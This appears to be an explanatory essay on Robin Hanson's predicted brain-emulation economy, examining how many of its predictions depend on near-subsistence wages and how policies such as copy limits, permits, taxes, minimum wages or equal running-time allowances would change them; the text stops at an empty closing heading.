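# How much of the predicted brain-emulation economy depends on near-subsistence wages

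## What is the emulation economy, and what is predicted about it?

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think, talk and work as that person would. Nobody has built one. Futurists and science fiction writers have discussed the idea for decades, often calling it "uploading", and have mostly asked whether it is possible, whether the result would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person as the original. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, instead asked what would happen to wages, cities, careers and customs once emulations did most of the world's work. His book *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes such a society ("em" is short for emulation), and he published a longer, revised edition in 2018.

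Copying a trained worker would cost little more than a computer for the copy to run on, so Hanson expects copies to multiply until competition pushes wages down to about the cost of that computer. Much of the rest of the book is about people who earn only that much. Readers who doubt that wages would fall this far, or who expect governments to restrict copying, will want to know how many of the book's other predictions depend on it.

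### What an emulation is

Hanson explains brain emulation by comparing it to moving old software onto a new computer. A programmer can write a new program that behaves like the old one, which requires understanding the old one in some detail. Or the programmer can write an emulator, software that makes the new machine act like the old machine, and run the old program on it unchanged. In the essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson proposed the second approach for the brain. Engineers would learn how each kind of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, record which cells connect to which in one person's head, and run the whole pattern on a computer. They would not need to know how the pattern produces a thought.

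In the TED talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson says brain emulation would require three technologies. The first is cheap, fast computers that can do many things in parallel, since brain cells all work at once. The second is scanners that can record an individual brain in fine spatial and chemical detail, showing where every cell is, what type it is and what it touches. The third is a working model of each cell type. Hanson reasons that people would see the change coming if computers or scanners were the last to be ready, but would be taken by surprise if cell models were.

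*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the brain's internal causes as well as its outward behaviour, at some chosen level of biological detail. It contrasts this with a simulation, such as a language model trained on somebody's diary. The language model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably give a plausible but made-up answer. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. This matters to employers because an emulated lawyer would bring the lawyer's whole training and judgement to a new case, including the parts the lawyer never wrote down.

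In an interview, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the journalist John Horgan asked Hanson why engineers should be able to emulate brains when scientists cannot explain them. Hanson answered that there are levels of explanation, and that an emulation needs only the lowest, which is how each type of cell processes signals. This is a fair answer if the cell models capture everything that matters, but nobody yet knows what that includes. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this a central unresolved question, with candidates including particular proteins, the glial cells that surround neurons, and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole regions at once.

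Work on brain emulation has so far reached only small animals. In September 2026, Google Research announced the largest brain map to date in *A connectomics milestone*. It shows the complete wiring of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, which has more than 166,000 neurons according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026). But the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies", because the map gives the number of connections between cells but not their exact strength or delays. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) estimated that full emulations of a fly or a larval zebrafish were three to eight years away and a human one probably a few decades away.

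### Copies, archives and speed

At any moment, an emulation can be described by a very long list of numbers that records the state of every modelled cell and connection. Copying that list onto blank hardware creates a second emulation with the same memories, skills and temperament, and the two begin to differ only as their experiences do. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that, unlike a human child, the copy needs no upbringing or schooling and can start work at once. A firm could train one emulation for a job and then make a thousand copies of it.

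A stored copy of the same list is a backup. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save one at least every five minutes of subjective time, or time as the emulation experiences it. After an accident, the archive's owner would restart the emulation from the last save, and the emulation would lose a few minutes of memory.

The more processors an emulation has, the faster its mind runs and the slower the world around it seems. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to rise in proportion to its speed, from about a million times slower than a human to about a million times faster. If an emulation at human speed costs *c* per hour, one at *s* times human speed costs *c* × *s* per calendar hour but experiences *s* hours in that time, so each hour of experience costs *c* at any speed in that range. Hanson's claim about wages concerns how close they come to this hardware cost, which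 includes energy, cooling and space.

Emulations would otherwise stay much as they were. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, a conversation with the writer Andy Fitch, Hanson said they would be hard to modify. An owner could switch them on and off, copy them, erase them and change their speed, but could make only a limited number of small adjustments, with limited effects. No one could redesign the brain because no one would understand its higher organisation. Emulations would therefore get angry, fall in love and compete for status as people do, which is Hanson's basis for applying research on humans to them.

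### How the book makes its predictions

Hanson makes one radical assumption, that emulations exist and are cheap to make, and tries to be conventional about everything else. He uses physics and electrical engineering to describe the hardware and its cooling, economics to describe wages, firms and growth, and sociology and psychology to describe friendship, religion and sex. In each field he relies on basic results on which specialists mostly agree. He aims for a scenario whose many details fit together, roughly as an economic historian might reconstruct a past society from partial records.

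Hanson makes several simplifying assumptions to keep the exercise manageable. Hanson mostly describes the new economy after it has settled down, and says much less about the upheaval before that. Hanson assumes that emulations will keep human habits that nobody can fully explain, such as swearing. Hanson also assumes that markets are competitive and governments regulate little. Hanson told Fitch that this last assumption makes it possible to get concrete results, and compared it to looking for lost keys under the lamppost. The assumption is only loosely a forecast, and it is not a recommendation. Hanson told the TED audience that the job was to work out "what's most likely to happen if we did the least to avoid it". Light regulation is therefore a baseline, which readers can change to work out what would follow.

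Hanson also assumed that ordinary artificial intelligence would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, which would leave a long period of high demand for emulated workers. The order of events in the book now looks doubtful, because artificial intelligence has advanced much faster than that and the Allen Institute estimates that human emulations are still decades off. The economics can still be worked out as a conditional, by asking how emulated people would live if they were the best workers available. According to Fitch, Hanson himself puts the odds of the whole forecast being accurate at less than one in a thousand.

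### The predictions

The society predicted by this method has many billions of inhabitants, perhaps trillions, most of whom do office work in virtual reality. Their surroundings look splendid, and they never go hungry, fall ill, or need to clean or cook. But an emulation exists only while someone pays for its hardware, and Hanson estimates that nearly all wages settle within about a factor of four of the hardware cost, which is the low-wage premise. Humans cannot compete at such wages, so they retire and live on their investments, mostly far from where emulations work.

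These are the main predictions about how the emulations themselves live:

- The economy doubles about once a month, or even faster. The industrial economy has taken about 15 years to double.
- A typical emulation runs at about 1,000 times human speed.
- Most emulations are in a few hot, tall, very dense cities, where pipes for cooling and transport take up about half of the volume.
- About 1,000 clans earn most of the wages. A clan is the set of all emulations copied from one original human. (In the TED talk Hanson spoke of a few hundred originals.)
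- At any one time most emulations are spurs, copies made for a short task and then ended, or retired to a very slow speed.
- Emulations work long days, perhaps 12 hours out of each subjective 24.
- Their values lie closer to those of subsistence farmers than to those of rich people today, with more regard for order, hierarchy, religion and hard work, and less for leisure, travel and variety.

In Hanson's scenario, an emulation's career lasts about a century of subjective time, and most workers are near their peak productivity age, which he places somewhere between 50 and a few hundred subjective years. Careers are nonetheless brief by the calendar, because at 1,000 times human speed, a hundred years of experience pass in about five weeks. The economy doubles only once or so in that time, whereas a person who works for 40 years today sees it double two or three times. A typical emulation therefore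 sees its world change slowly, and Hanson expects emulations of about this speed or faster to finish their careers before their jobs change much. The whole era might last only a year or two by the calendar, which is a thousand years or more for its inhabitants.

A spur's life is short. An emulation might split one off at the start of a working day, and by the end of that day the spur is gone or retired. Many spur tasks take about an hour of subjective time, which at the typical speed is under four seconds on a human clock. The emulation that made the spur carries on with no memory of the task.

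In the talk, Hanson gives the example of a plumber who remembers working two hours a day for the last 20 years and spending the rest at leisure. Every day, the plumber became a thousand copies. Each did a two-hour job, and only one continued to the next day. Well over 99 percent of the hours that the copies lived were work, although the plumber remembers an easy life. So a statement about "most emulations" at a given moment can be true while describing almost nothing that any long-lived emulation remembers. The prediction that most emulations are spurs is one such statement, and it is consistent with century-long careers.

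Some of these predictions depend on low wages more than others. The prediction about values does so explicitly. Hanson argued to Fitch that people have drifted away from farming-era attitudes over the last few centuries because they have grown rich, and that those attitudes will plausibly return if emulation brings back near-subsistence wages. The prediction of dense cities is based instead on minds so fast that a journey, or even a delayed signal, seems to take a very long time. Low wages also make behaviour easier to predict in general. Hanson told the TED audience that predicting what rich creatures will do requires knowing a lot about what they want, while poor ones "mostly do what it takes to survive". Higher pay could therefore make some of the predictions wrong and others only harder to make.

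Hanson lists laws against copying among the variations on his main scenario, and discusses each only briefly. If such laws existed and worked, there would be far fewer emulations than employers wanted, and each could charge many times its hardware cost for an hour of labour. Which of the predictions would still hold if emulations were scarce and well paid?

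## Why would free copying push wages down to hardware cost?

Wages are low in Hanson's scenario because workers are easy to copy. As long as another copy of a trained worker would earn more than its computer costs to run, someone has a reason to make it, and each new copy lowers the wage for that kind of work a little. Hanson set out the argument in the 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First*, using the example of a contract lawyer.

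### The lawyer's decision

Hanson imagines a lawyer who is an emulation and doesn't care either way whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start with only her memories and skills. He supposes she would agree if the copy would consider its life worth living. That depends on whether a lawyer's wages, plus interest on any savings the copy receives, would cover some minimum standard of living.

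Suppose lawyers earn well above the lowest income at which an emulated lawyer would agree to be copied. A new copy can then borrow the price of its own computer, repay the loan from its wages and still be glad to exist. Lenders profit from these loans, so they offer more. The lawyer and her copies keep accepting, and as the number of lawyers grows, the wage falls to that minimum.

By then there are more contract lawyers than before, but many of the original ones have lost their work, and a large fraction of those still working are copies of her. Other lawyers may find copying distasteful or insist on a better life for their copies, but that does not protect their wages, because clients can hire her copies instead. Hanson uses "wage" to mean pay for a given amount of work, so a lawyer who drafts contracts twice as fast can still charge twice as much per hour.

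Wages would also fall in trades that no emulation has learned yet. If surveyors earn more than the minimum an emulation needs plus the cost of learning to survey, lenders will pay to train one emulation and then to copy it. Hanson expected some delays, partly because early emulations would lack good bodies, which would protect janitors for longer than programmers. Learning a job would also take time, because people learn most of it by working beside colleagues. In creative trades, many copies of the same emulation might think too much alike.

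### The wage formula

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson described where the wage for each type of job would settle once factories could make emulation computers quickly and in large numbers. As a formula, it is:

wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + entry payoff

The entry payoff is whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for that type of job.

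As an invented example, suppose hardware costs $1 per hour, training a tax accountant costs $1 million, and each trained copy works for 10,000 hours. If only one copy works, training adds $100 to the cost of each hour. With 100 copies it adds $1, and with 10,000 copies it adds one cent. If the entry payoff is ten cents per hour, the hourly wage with 10,000 copies is $1.11. The wage multiple, which is the hourly wage divided by the hourly hardware cost, is then 1.11. Human accountants can never get near this, because each of them has to be trained separately.

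The entry payoff is needed because a clan pays for training before any of its copies earn anything. A rival that expected a price war to wipe out its margin would not train, and the first clan could keep charging a monopoly price. In *Boost For Being Best*, a draft for the revised edition of the book, Hanson estimated a related margin, which is how much more the best clan can charge for being better than the runner-up. If ability follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 billion people is about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean but only about 0.15 standard deviations above the second best. Given how widely wages vary today, that makes the best person at a task a little over 3 percent more productive than the second best. Hanson gives reasons to expect a larger margin, including that most real distributions have thicker tails and that the top few clans might partly coordinate.

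Once the accountant has 10,000 trained copies, each copy without a job might accept any wage above $1 an hour to stay in existence. If they all did, nobody would recover the $1 million training cost. Hanson answers that clans negotiate wages as a unit, and that clans that cannot do this fail to cover their costs and disappear. The argument therefore depends on copies of the same person holding to a common price while different clans undercut one another.

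An emulation must also pay for its hardware while it rests. If hardware costs $1 per hour and the emulation works 12 hours out of 24, it must earn $2 for each hour of work to stay running. Only a copy that works almost all the time can live on an hourly wage close to the hourly cost of its hardware.

### Conditions for the fall in wages

The argument assumes that copying is legal and cheap, that factories can make computers quickly, that enough capable people agree to be copied, and that copies of different people don't band together to keep wages up. The book states the last two assumptions explicitly, in a passage on "Malthusian" wages that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted at Econlib.

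A shortage of computers would have a different effect from a shortage of copies. Suppose an hour of a lawyer's work is worth $50 to clients, and a computer costs $1 an hour to build and run, but factories have made only a few. If copying is free, potential copies will bid for those few machines until the rent is close to $50 an hour. The lawyers then earn about $50 an hour and pay nearly all of it to the computers' owners. If the law limits copies and computers are plentiful, the rent stays near $1 and the lawyers keep the difference. Slow factories alone would therefore make computer owners rich and leave emulations about as poor as before. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar result for an economy in which artificial intelligence can do all valuable work. Wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing resources required, which is what those resources could earn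 in their best other use.

Better technology has raised human wages for two centuries. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard model of production to examine whether it could also keep up the wages of artificial workers. Output is *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b*, where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is other capital such as factories and roads, and *a* and *b* are positive numbers that add up to at most 1. The wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is *a* × *A* × *L*^(*a*−1) × *K*^*b*. Because *a* is less than 1, the wage falls as workers multiply, unless technology or capital grows fast enough to compensate. Barnett thinks such growth could compensate for many years, until innovation approaches physical limits.

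Free copying makes it harder for an invention to raise wages, because the number of workers responds to the wage. Suppose *a* = 0.5 and an invention doubles *A*. The wage doubles at first, so a new copy earns twice what it costs. Investors keep making copies until there are four times as many workers and the wage is back where it started. How long this takes depends on how fast factories can produce more computers, which also matters for Hanson's growth forecast.

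### How many willing people are enough?

Most people today would probably refuse to create copies of themselves to work for bare upkeep, and Hanson conceded in 1994 that few people who would make productive emulations would work at subsistence levels. But he argued that a few would be enough to push wages down to that level, provided there were too many of them to collude to keep wages high.

In the book, Hanson estimates that almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of hardware cost by the time 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and 1,000 useful mind tweaks (small adjustments to an emulated brain) are available. If every tweak worked on every person, employers could choose among a million variants. A thousand people is about one in eight million of those now alive.

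The people willing to work for low pay also have to be good at the work. According to *Boost For Being Best*, the best person in the world at a task is four to five times as productive as the median person. If only people of median ability accepted low pay, the best could charge four to five times the hardware cost before employers switched to the cheaper workers. But suppose that one person in a million is willing, or about 8,000 people, and that willingness is unrelated to ability. The most able of them would be about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean. On Hanson's figures, the best person in the world would be a little less than twice as productive as that person, and so could charge a little less than twice the hardware cost. Hanson does not make this calculation, but it suggests that a small willing minority could bring wages within a factor of four of hardware cost.

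His other reply is that emulations willing to work for low wages would soon become the majority. Human values change slowly across generations, partly because children only loosely resemble their parents. But a copy starts with exactly the values of the emulation it came from, and factories can produce copies as fast as somebody will pay for them. People who accept low wages and value life even when it is hard would therefore multiply while others did not. Lenders would speed this up by seeking capable people with unusually modest or flexible demands, since they would be most likely to repay.

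Hanson expected this process to favour lineages that earned the highest long-term return on everything they bought, including leisure. These lineages would not be as poor as possible, but they would give up luxuries that did not make them more productive. Emulations who made copies just because they liked having them would become numerous for a while, then lose wealth and numbers to those who copied only when it was profitable.

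Caplan asked at Econlib (2016) why employers who can choose a tiny sample of humanity to copy would not choose humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Such people would easily keep wages low, but they would be a poor match for the ordinary humans on whom Hanson bases many of his predictions about friendship, love and politics. If selection can easily supply such willing workers, it is less certain that research on typical people applies to them.

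### What subsistence means for an emulation

Emulations earning subsistence wages would not go hungry. In a passage that Caplan quotes, the book adds that they need not suffer exhaustion, pain or sudden unexpected death either. They must pay for hardware, energy, cooling, space, structural support and communication lines, according to the opening chapters after the book's *Introduction*. Luxurious virtual surroundings add little to these expenses, because they cost far less to run than a brain does. A poor emulation might therefore live in something like a palace, but it could not afford to stop working for long.

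Emulations' lives could differ greatly within the factor of four. If hardware costs $1 an hour, an emulation that earns $4 an hour and works half the time keeps half its income after paying for its computer. At $2 an hour, it has nothing left. *Book review*, a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, criticized the book for not making clear whether wages would be 50 percent above subsistence or 1 percent. In a reply below the review, a commenter, apparently Hanson, agreed that the book should have been clearer and guessed that 10 percent was typical. At that level, an emulation that works half the time would earn $2.20 an hour.

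Pay would also become more equal across occupations. Law firms pay lawyers more than janitors today partly because fewer people can do legal work. If anyone could copy the best lawyer as easily as the best janitor, that scarcity would disappear, and differences in pay would mostly reflect the cost of training. Hanson expects employers to respond by hiring more lawyers and fewer janitors.

Caplan doubts that the comforts would last, because if pain or the threat of it made emulations work harder, those who controlled them would use it. The book argues that employers in advanced industrial jobs today hardly ever use pain, which suggests that it motivates poorly. Caplan replies that their employees would simply quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists could not, and fear motivated them powerfully. This is a strong objection if emulations are slaves. Hanson told io9 that supply and demand does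 not settle whether they would be, but that slavery brings little profit when wages are near subsistence. An owner who spends $1 an hour on hardware makes ten cents an hour from a worker whose labour is worth $1.10, and $9 from one whose labour is worth $10. Higher wages would therefore give people more reason to steal or enslave copies.

### The median and the average

Hanson's claim is about the emulation with the median income. He explained this choice in an online exchange with the computer engineer Wei Dai about the long-run future. Dai had listed six ways humanity might avoid living near subsistence, including a world government that limited population and defences strong enough to let individual nations limit their own. Hanson replied that he was mostly predicting median income. Strong defences might keep the median high in countries that limited their populations, but they would not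 guarantee a high median for the world.

Dai asked why the median mattered more than the average, and Hanson answered that theory predicts the median more clearly. Dai thought this focus could be a bias, since people may care about the average. For example, one person with half the world's income could preserve a great deal of nature even if everyone else lived at subsistence.

Average income can be well above the median. If a million emulations receive $1.10 an hour each and one investor receives $1.1 million an hour, the average is about $2.20 and the median is still $1.10. Free copying limits wages but does not similarly limit income from land, shares or patents, so Hanson can expect retired humans to live comfortably on their investments while most emulations have little to spare. A few very rich emulations, or a high average income, would be consistent with the low-wage premise.

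### Low wages, large numbers and selection

In Hanson's scenario, free copying produces low wages, an enormous population and the dominance of a few very productive people. These results occur together, but they do not always depend on one another.

A large population can be well paid. Caplan points out in *Good News About Subsistence* that human numbers and income per person have risen together. Endless doubling would eventually make people poorer, but a vast increase from today's level need not. Emulation wages would depend on the number of copies relative to the number employers would hire at hardware cost. In Barnett's model, if technology and other capital stay fixed, the wage, as a multiple of hardware cost, is that ratio raised to the power *a* − 1, so wages rise as the number of copies falls. Suppose free copying would lead to a trillion emulations, but a law capped the number at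 10 billion, which is still more than the number of humans today. With a hundredth as many workers and *a* = 0.5, each would earn ten times the hardware cost.

A single clan that made fewer copies could not raise its members' wages much, because other clans would supply the missing workers. It could still divide its investments among fewer members. Caplan cites a similar argument by the economist Steven Landsburg that a family can raise its own income per person by having fewer children.

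Selection can also continue at high wages. If a law capped emulations at 10 billion but let employers choose whom to copy, they would still want the most productive people, and a few clans might fill most of the places. Those clans would no longer need to be the ones most willing to work for very little. If a law instead allowed unlimited copying but required the same number of copies of every human, wages would still fall and the population would still be enormous, but no clan could outgrow another. The effect of a restriction depends on whether it limits the total amount of labour, each person's share of it, or both.

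## What would it take to restrict copying and keep wages high?

A government could restrict copying and still leave emulations poor. Wages stay well above hardware cost only if employers can buy far fewer hours of emulated work than they would want if wages only covered hardware cost. The most obvious rule, a limit on the number of emulations, may not raise wages at all. Even if a rule does raise wages, the emulations doing the work are better off only if they keep the difference between their wages and their hardware costs, and under some rules they would not.

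To compare the rules, suppose that hardware costs $1 per subjective hour and that free copying would lead to a trillion emulations working at human speed. Suppose also that wages follow Barnett's production model with *a* = 0.5, so cutting labour to a hundredth of that amount raises the wage to $10. These numbers are invented, and only the comparison matters.

### A limit on numbers

A headcount limit caps how many emulations exist at one time but not how fast they run. If the limit were a billion and all the emulations ran at human speed, they would supply a thousandth of the labour that free copying would, and the wage would be about $32 an hour.

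They would have a strong reason to run faster, because hardware cost rises only in proportion to speed. Let *w* be the wage and *c* the hardware cost, both per subjective hour, and let *s* be the emulation's speed as a multiple of human speed. In each hour on the clock, the emulation experiences *s* hours, earns *s* × *w* and pays *s* × *c*, so:

net earnings per clock hour = *s* × (*w* − *c*)

At a wage of $32, an emulation at human speed earns $31 per clock hour after hardware costs, and one at 1,000 times human speed earns $31,000. As all emulations speed up, they offer more hours of work and the wage falls, but each still gains by running faster as long as the wage is above $1. A billion minds at 1,000 times human speed supply as much labour as a trillion at human speed, which is the amount that originally brought wages down to hardware cost. Hanson expects hardware cost to rise in proportion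 to speed until about a million times human speed, so even a limit of one million emulations might not protect wages.

An emulation that earns $1.10 for each hour it experiences, and needs $1 of that to keep running, has to work ten hours to pay for one hour off. This is true at 1,000 times human speed as well as at human speed. The faster emulation has $100 left over per clock hour, but it experiences 1,000 hours in that time, so it has only ten cents to spare for each.

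This speed loophole has limits. Hanson told io9 that emulations that run big, slow systems such as supertankers can be slow themselves. A pilot gains little from thinking 1,000 times faster if the ship still turns slowly. One fast pilot might look after many ships in rotation, but would have to keep track of them all. Pay could therefore stay high in jobs where something slow needs one mind's continuous attention, though most emulations in Hanson's scenario do office work.

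Faster emulations also reach the end of their careers sooner in calendar time. Hanson expects emulations to become too inflexible to compete within a few subjective centuries, and at 1,000 times human speed a century passes in about five weeks. A headcount limit would have to specify whether a fresh copy from the archive can take a retired emulation's place. If it can, the place can always be filled by an emulation in its prime, and the loophole remains. If the limit instead covered every emulation ever made, each place would provide only one career's worth of work, and running the emulation faster would only finish that work sooner.

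A government could close the loophole by limiting speed as well as numbers. It could also directly limit running time, which is the total subjective time that all copies of a mind live through, at work and at leisure. Two emulations at human speed use two hours of running time per clock hour, as does one emulation at twice human speed.

### Permits and taxes

If permits are sold, the government fixes the total running time and lets people buy and sell the rights to it. Suppose it issues enough permits for 10 billion emulations at human speed, which makes the wage $10 an hour. If a permit for one hour cost $4 and the hardware cost $1, a worker would have $5 left. But many potential copies would be glad to exist for less than that, and lenders would back them. They would bid up the permit price until it was near $9.

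The worker then earns $10, pays $1 for hardware and $9 for the permit, and has nothing left. The wage multiple is 10, yet the worker is as poor as in Hanson's main scenario. The worker can't afford more rest either, because an hour of leisure uses an hour of running time, which costs $10.

The gain goes to whoever first owns the permits. If the government auctions them, it collects $9 for every hour an emulation runs. If it gives every human an equal share, they can all live partly on permit income without working. An emulation that owned permits could also live well, but its comfort would come from owning them, since it could earn the same $9 an hour by pausing and renting them out.

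A tax on running time has nearly the same effect as permits. If the tax is $9 an hour, investors keep making copies until the wage falls to $10, which just covers the tax and the hardware. The government sets the price of running time and the market determines the quantity, the reverse of what happens with permits.

The two policies have different effects as hardware gets cheaper. In *Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects the cost of computing hardware to fall exponentially during the era, and median wages to fall with it. Suppose hardware drops from $1 to 50 cents and nothing else changes. With permits, the amount of labour stays the same, so the wage stays at $10 and the price of a permit rises to $9.50. With the tax, new copies bring the wage down to $9.50, and the amount of labour grows by about 11 percent.

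Hanson argued in 1994 that politicians who felt forced to act should tax uploads and copies rather than forbid them, and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. Total wealth would grow more slowly than with untaxed copying, but faster than in a world without uploads. He acknowledged that such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich, if each copy counts as a person. He also thought especially heavy taxes on uploads might be unwise, because violence is more common between groups that live apart than between integrated ones.

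If the government refunded the tax to emulations at $9 for every hour they ran, the refund would cancel the tax and rapid copying would resume. To make emulations richer without encouraging more copying, the government would have to pay an amount that does not grow with the number of copies, such as a fixed sum for each original human, divided among that person's copies.

The effect of a tax also depends on what the government taxes. A tax of $9 per clock hour on each emulation, regardless of speed, adds less than a cent per subjective hour for a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, so it has the same loophole as a headcount limit. A one-time fee of $9 for making a copy would raise the cost of a spur that works for one hour from $1 to $10, but it would add less than a tenth of a cent per hour for a copy that works 10,000 hours.

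### Minimum wages

A minimum wage sets a floor on pay and leaves copying legal. If employers must pay at least $10 per subjective hour, they will buy only the hours that are worth at least that much to them. A copy without a job could not pay for its hardware, so lenders would have little reason to fund one. Hanson agreed in the io9 interview that such laws could force wages up, but said they could put places that adopted them at a disadvantage.

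Employers could take back much of the increase. Many potential copies would want a job that pays $9 an hour more than upkeep, so employers could charge for it. They might charge workers $10 an hour for hardware that costs $1, or sell the jobs to clans. The government would have to regulate those charges too. It would also have to define the minimum wage in subjective hours, because $10 per clock hour is only one cent per subjective hour at 1,000 times human speed.

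Clans that own businesses could avoid a minimum-wage law more easily, because they can pay their members out of profits instead of wages. For example, a clan of emulated accountants could sell finished tax returns instead of working for a client's firm. Hanson also expected business people to evade the law by secretly running copies of themselves, and to do so more eagerly the higher the minimum was.

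### Restraint by the clans themselves

Clans, or families of copies, might keep wages high without any law. Hanson expected in 1994 that some clans would centralise decisions about how many copies to make so that they could control prices. Software companies similarly charge much more for a program than another copy costs them, to recover what they spent on writing it.

Barnett's model gives a rough idea of how far this could go, though neither Hanson nor Barnett makes the calculation. Suppose *n* clans of equal size do interchangeable work, and each chooses its number of copies to maximise its total income after hardware costs. An extra copy brings in a wage but slightly lowers the pay of the copies that the clan already has. The clan stops when the two effects balance, which gives:

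wage = hardware cost ÷ (1 − (1 − *a*) ÷ *n*)

With *a* = 0.5 and 1,000 clans, the wage is only 0.05 percent above hardware cost. With ten clans it is about 5 percent above. If all clans acted as one, the wage would be twice the hardware cost. Restricting copying further would reduce their total income, because they would lose more from having fewer workers than they gained from higher pay.

Clans would therefore hold the wage at $10 only if they cared more about the income of each copy than about that of the whole clan. They would also have to trust one another to keep an agreement to limit copying. If one of 1,000 equal clans doubled its numbers, the total labour supply would rise by 0.1 percent, the wage would fall by about half a cent, and that clan would almost double its income.

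A few clans could charge more in a trade only they had learned, especially if clients had no good substitute. But a large, lasting gap between wages and hardware cost across the whole economy would probably require a law.

### The equal allowance

An equal allowance gives every original person the same yearly amount of running time, which they can use only for emulations of themselves and cannot sell. With an allowance of ten subjective years per calendar year, a person could have one emulation at ten times human speed or ten emulations at human speed. A single emulation at 1,000 times human speed would use up the allowance in under four days and then have to wait for the next year.

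This rule closes the speed loophole. A calendar year has 8,760 hours, so if an allowance is *A* subjective years per calendar year and the emulations work all the time:

net earnings per year = *A* × 8,760 × (*w* − *c*)

With an allowance of ten years of experience and a wage of $10 an hour, each hour worked earns $9 more than it costs, for a total surplus of about $788,000. Speed and the number of copies don't appear in the formula, so the total is the same whether one fast emulation earns it or ten slower ones share it. An emulation that rested half the time would still have a surplus of $4 per hour, averaged over work and rest.

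No outsider can bid for the allowance, so competition does not turn the $9 into a permit price. But an original human could still charge their own copies to use it. A retired surgeon, for example, could let ten emulated copies run on the surgeon's allowance for $9 an hour each, which would make the surgeon rich and leave the copies poor. The ban on selling therefore has to cover charging one's own copies, so that the emulation that does the work keeps what it earns.

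The allowance must also be small enough to keep wages high. The table assumes that 8 billion people each use their full allowance and that the emulations work all the time.

| Subjective years allowed per calendar year | Total labour, as emulations at human speed | Hourly wage when hardware costs $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 billion | about $11 |
| 10 | 80 billion | about $3.50 |
| 100 | 800 billion | about $1.10 |

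With these numbers, even an allowance of ten years would keep the wage to no more than four times the cost of hardware, which is the range Hanson predicts under free copying. An allowance of 100 years would hardly raise wages. Wages would be higher than in the table if many people never had themselves scanned, or if emulations took a lot of time off, because employers would have fewer hours to buy.

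The main test case for Hanson's predictions is an equal allowance that applies everywhere and keeps wages at around ten times hardware cost. How many subjective years it would take to reach that wage depends on how much emulated labour employers want. This case removes the low-wage premise more completely than permits or taxes would, because emulations are well paid and keep their pay.

### Coordination and surveillance

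Hanson observes that many legal regimes could govern the creation of emulations. He writes that the rest of his book depends mainly on people usually creating emulations to fill jobs that produce a value of a few times the hardware cost. Strong global coordination to regulate copying could prevent this, but it would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. An effective restriction would therefore remove a condition on which Hanson's later chapters rest, because employers would leave many jobs unfilled even though the work was worth several times the hardware cost.

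The variations near the end of the book include stronger global governance as well as laws restricting copying.

Restrictions on copying would have to be global because emulations could do business from any country that allowed it. Hanson wrote in 1994 that without a world government or strong agreements among many countries, a ban would only delay uploads until some country developed them. He later told io9 that if most places were slow and cautious, the emulation economy would grow in the few that were not, and those would soon dominate the world. A country that restricted copying would also have to keep out work done abroad. If its companies could send their contracts to emulated lawyers in a country with unrestricted copying, its own emulated lawyers could not keep charging ten times their hardware cost.

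Surveillance is necessary because high wages make illegal copies profitable. In the blog post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson warns that people might copy somebody against their will onto a secret computer and force the copy to work. Detecting this might require continually inspecting every object that could contain a computer. Hanson thinks letting wages fall close to subsistence would be far more robust, since it would remove most of the temptation.

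The post supports this with the economist Paul Krugman's account of Russian serfdom. By 1300, Europe was so crowded that free workers cost little more than their upkeep, and serfdom had disappeared. In the 16th century, gunpowder made the steppe nomads less dangerous and opened rich lands to Russian settlement. Labour became scarce, and the ruling class tied peasants to the land to keep them from bargaining for more. The example is good evidence that scarce labour can give the powerful a reason to use force, but Russian landowners had the state's support, while people with hidden copies would be acting against the state.

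Hidden copies would also lower wages for everyone else. If they supplied as much labour as the 10 billion legal emulations in the permit example, the wage would fall from $10 to about $7. A restriction could therefore keep wages well above hardware cost despite a moderate amount of cheating.

To enforce a limit on running time, inspectors would have to measure how fast each mind runs as well as count the minds. Hanson says a city might weight votes by speed, because one vote per emulation would work badly, but that this would require intrusive monitoring. Spurs could make monitoring less intrusive. The police could make a spur that examines private records, reports only violations of the law, and then ends. Such a spur could count the copies running on a company's computers without revealing the company's secrets, provided the police knew where the computers were.

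### Other ways to avoid subsistence

Wei Dai's *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* lists six ways that incomes could be high in humanity's long-run future in general, and three of them involve deliberate limits on population. A world government might impose limits everywhere, or strong defences might let nations impose their own. A commenter added that strong defences would raise the world's median income only if something else led a large majority of nations to adopt such limits. Competition might also favour limits, because nations that raised too many people and built too few machines would lose power until they changed course or stronger nations took them over. Dai believed this was why China adopted its one-child policy. Hanson replied that Dai needed to learn more economic growth theory.

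Dai's other three scenarios do not depend on such limits:

- Economic growth continues without limit, because physics or the nature of value turns out to allow it. Hanson answered that present physics is good enough to estimate the limits, even if it cannot prove them.
- Ideas that lead people to spend their resources on spreading the ideas, and not on having children, keep winning out. Hanson objected that having children can be a good way to spread an idea.
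- Disease, war, natural disasters or other calamities regularly reduce the population.

Copying would weaken some of the forces that can keep wages high. A plague or war that killed most humans would leave labour scarce for decades, but archived copies could replace lost emulations as fast as factories could build computers. Nearly everybody would have to accept ideas that discouraged copying, because a few willing people could supply most of the workers. Unlimited growth would keep wages high only if it outpaced copying. A legal restriction on copying avoids these problems because it limits the supply of new workers directly.

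### Sorting the predictions

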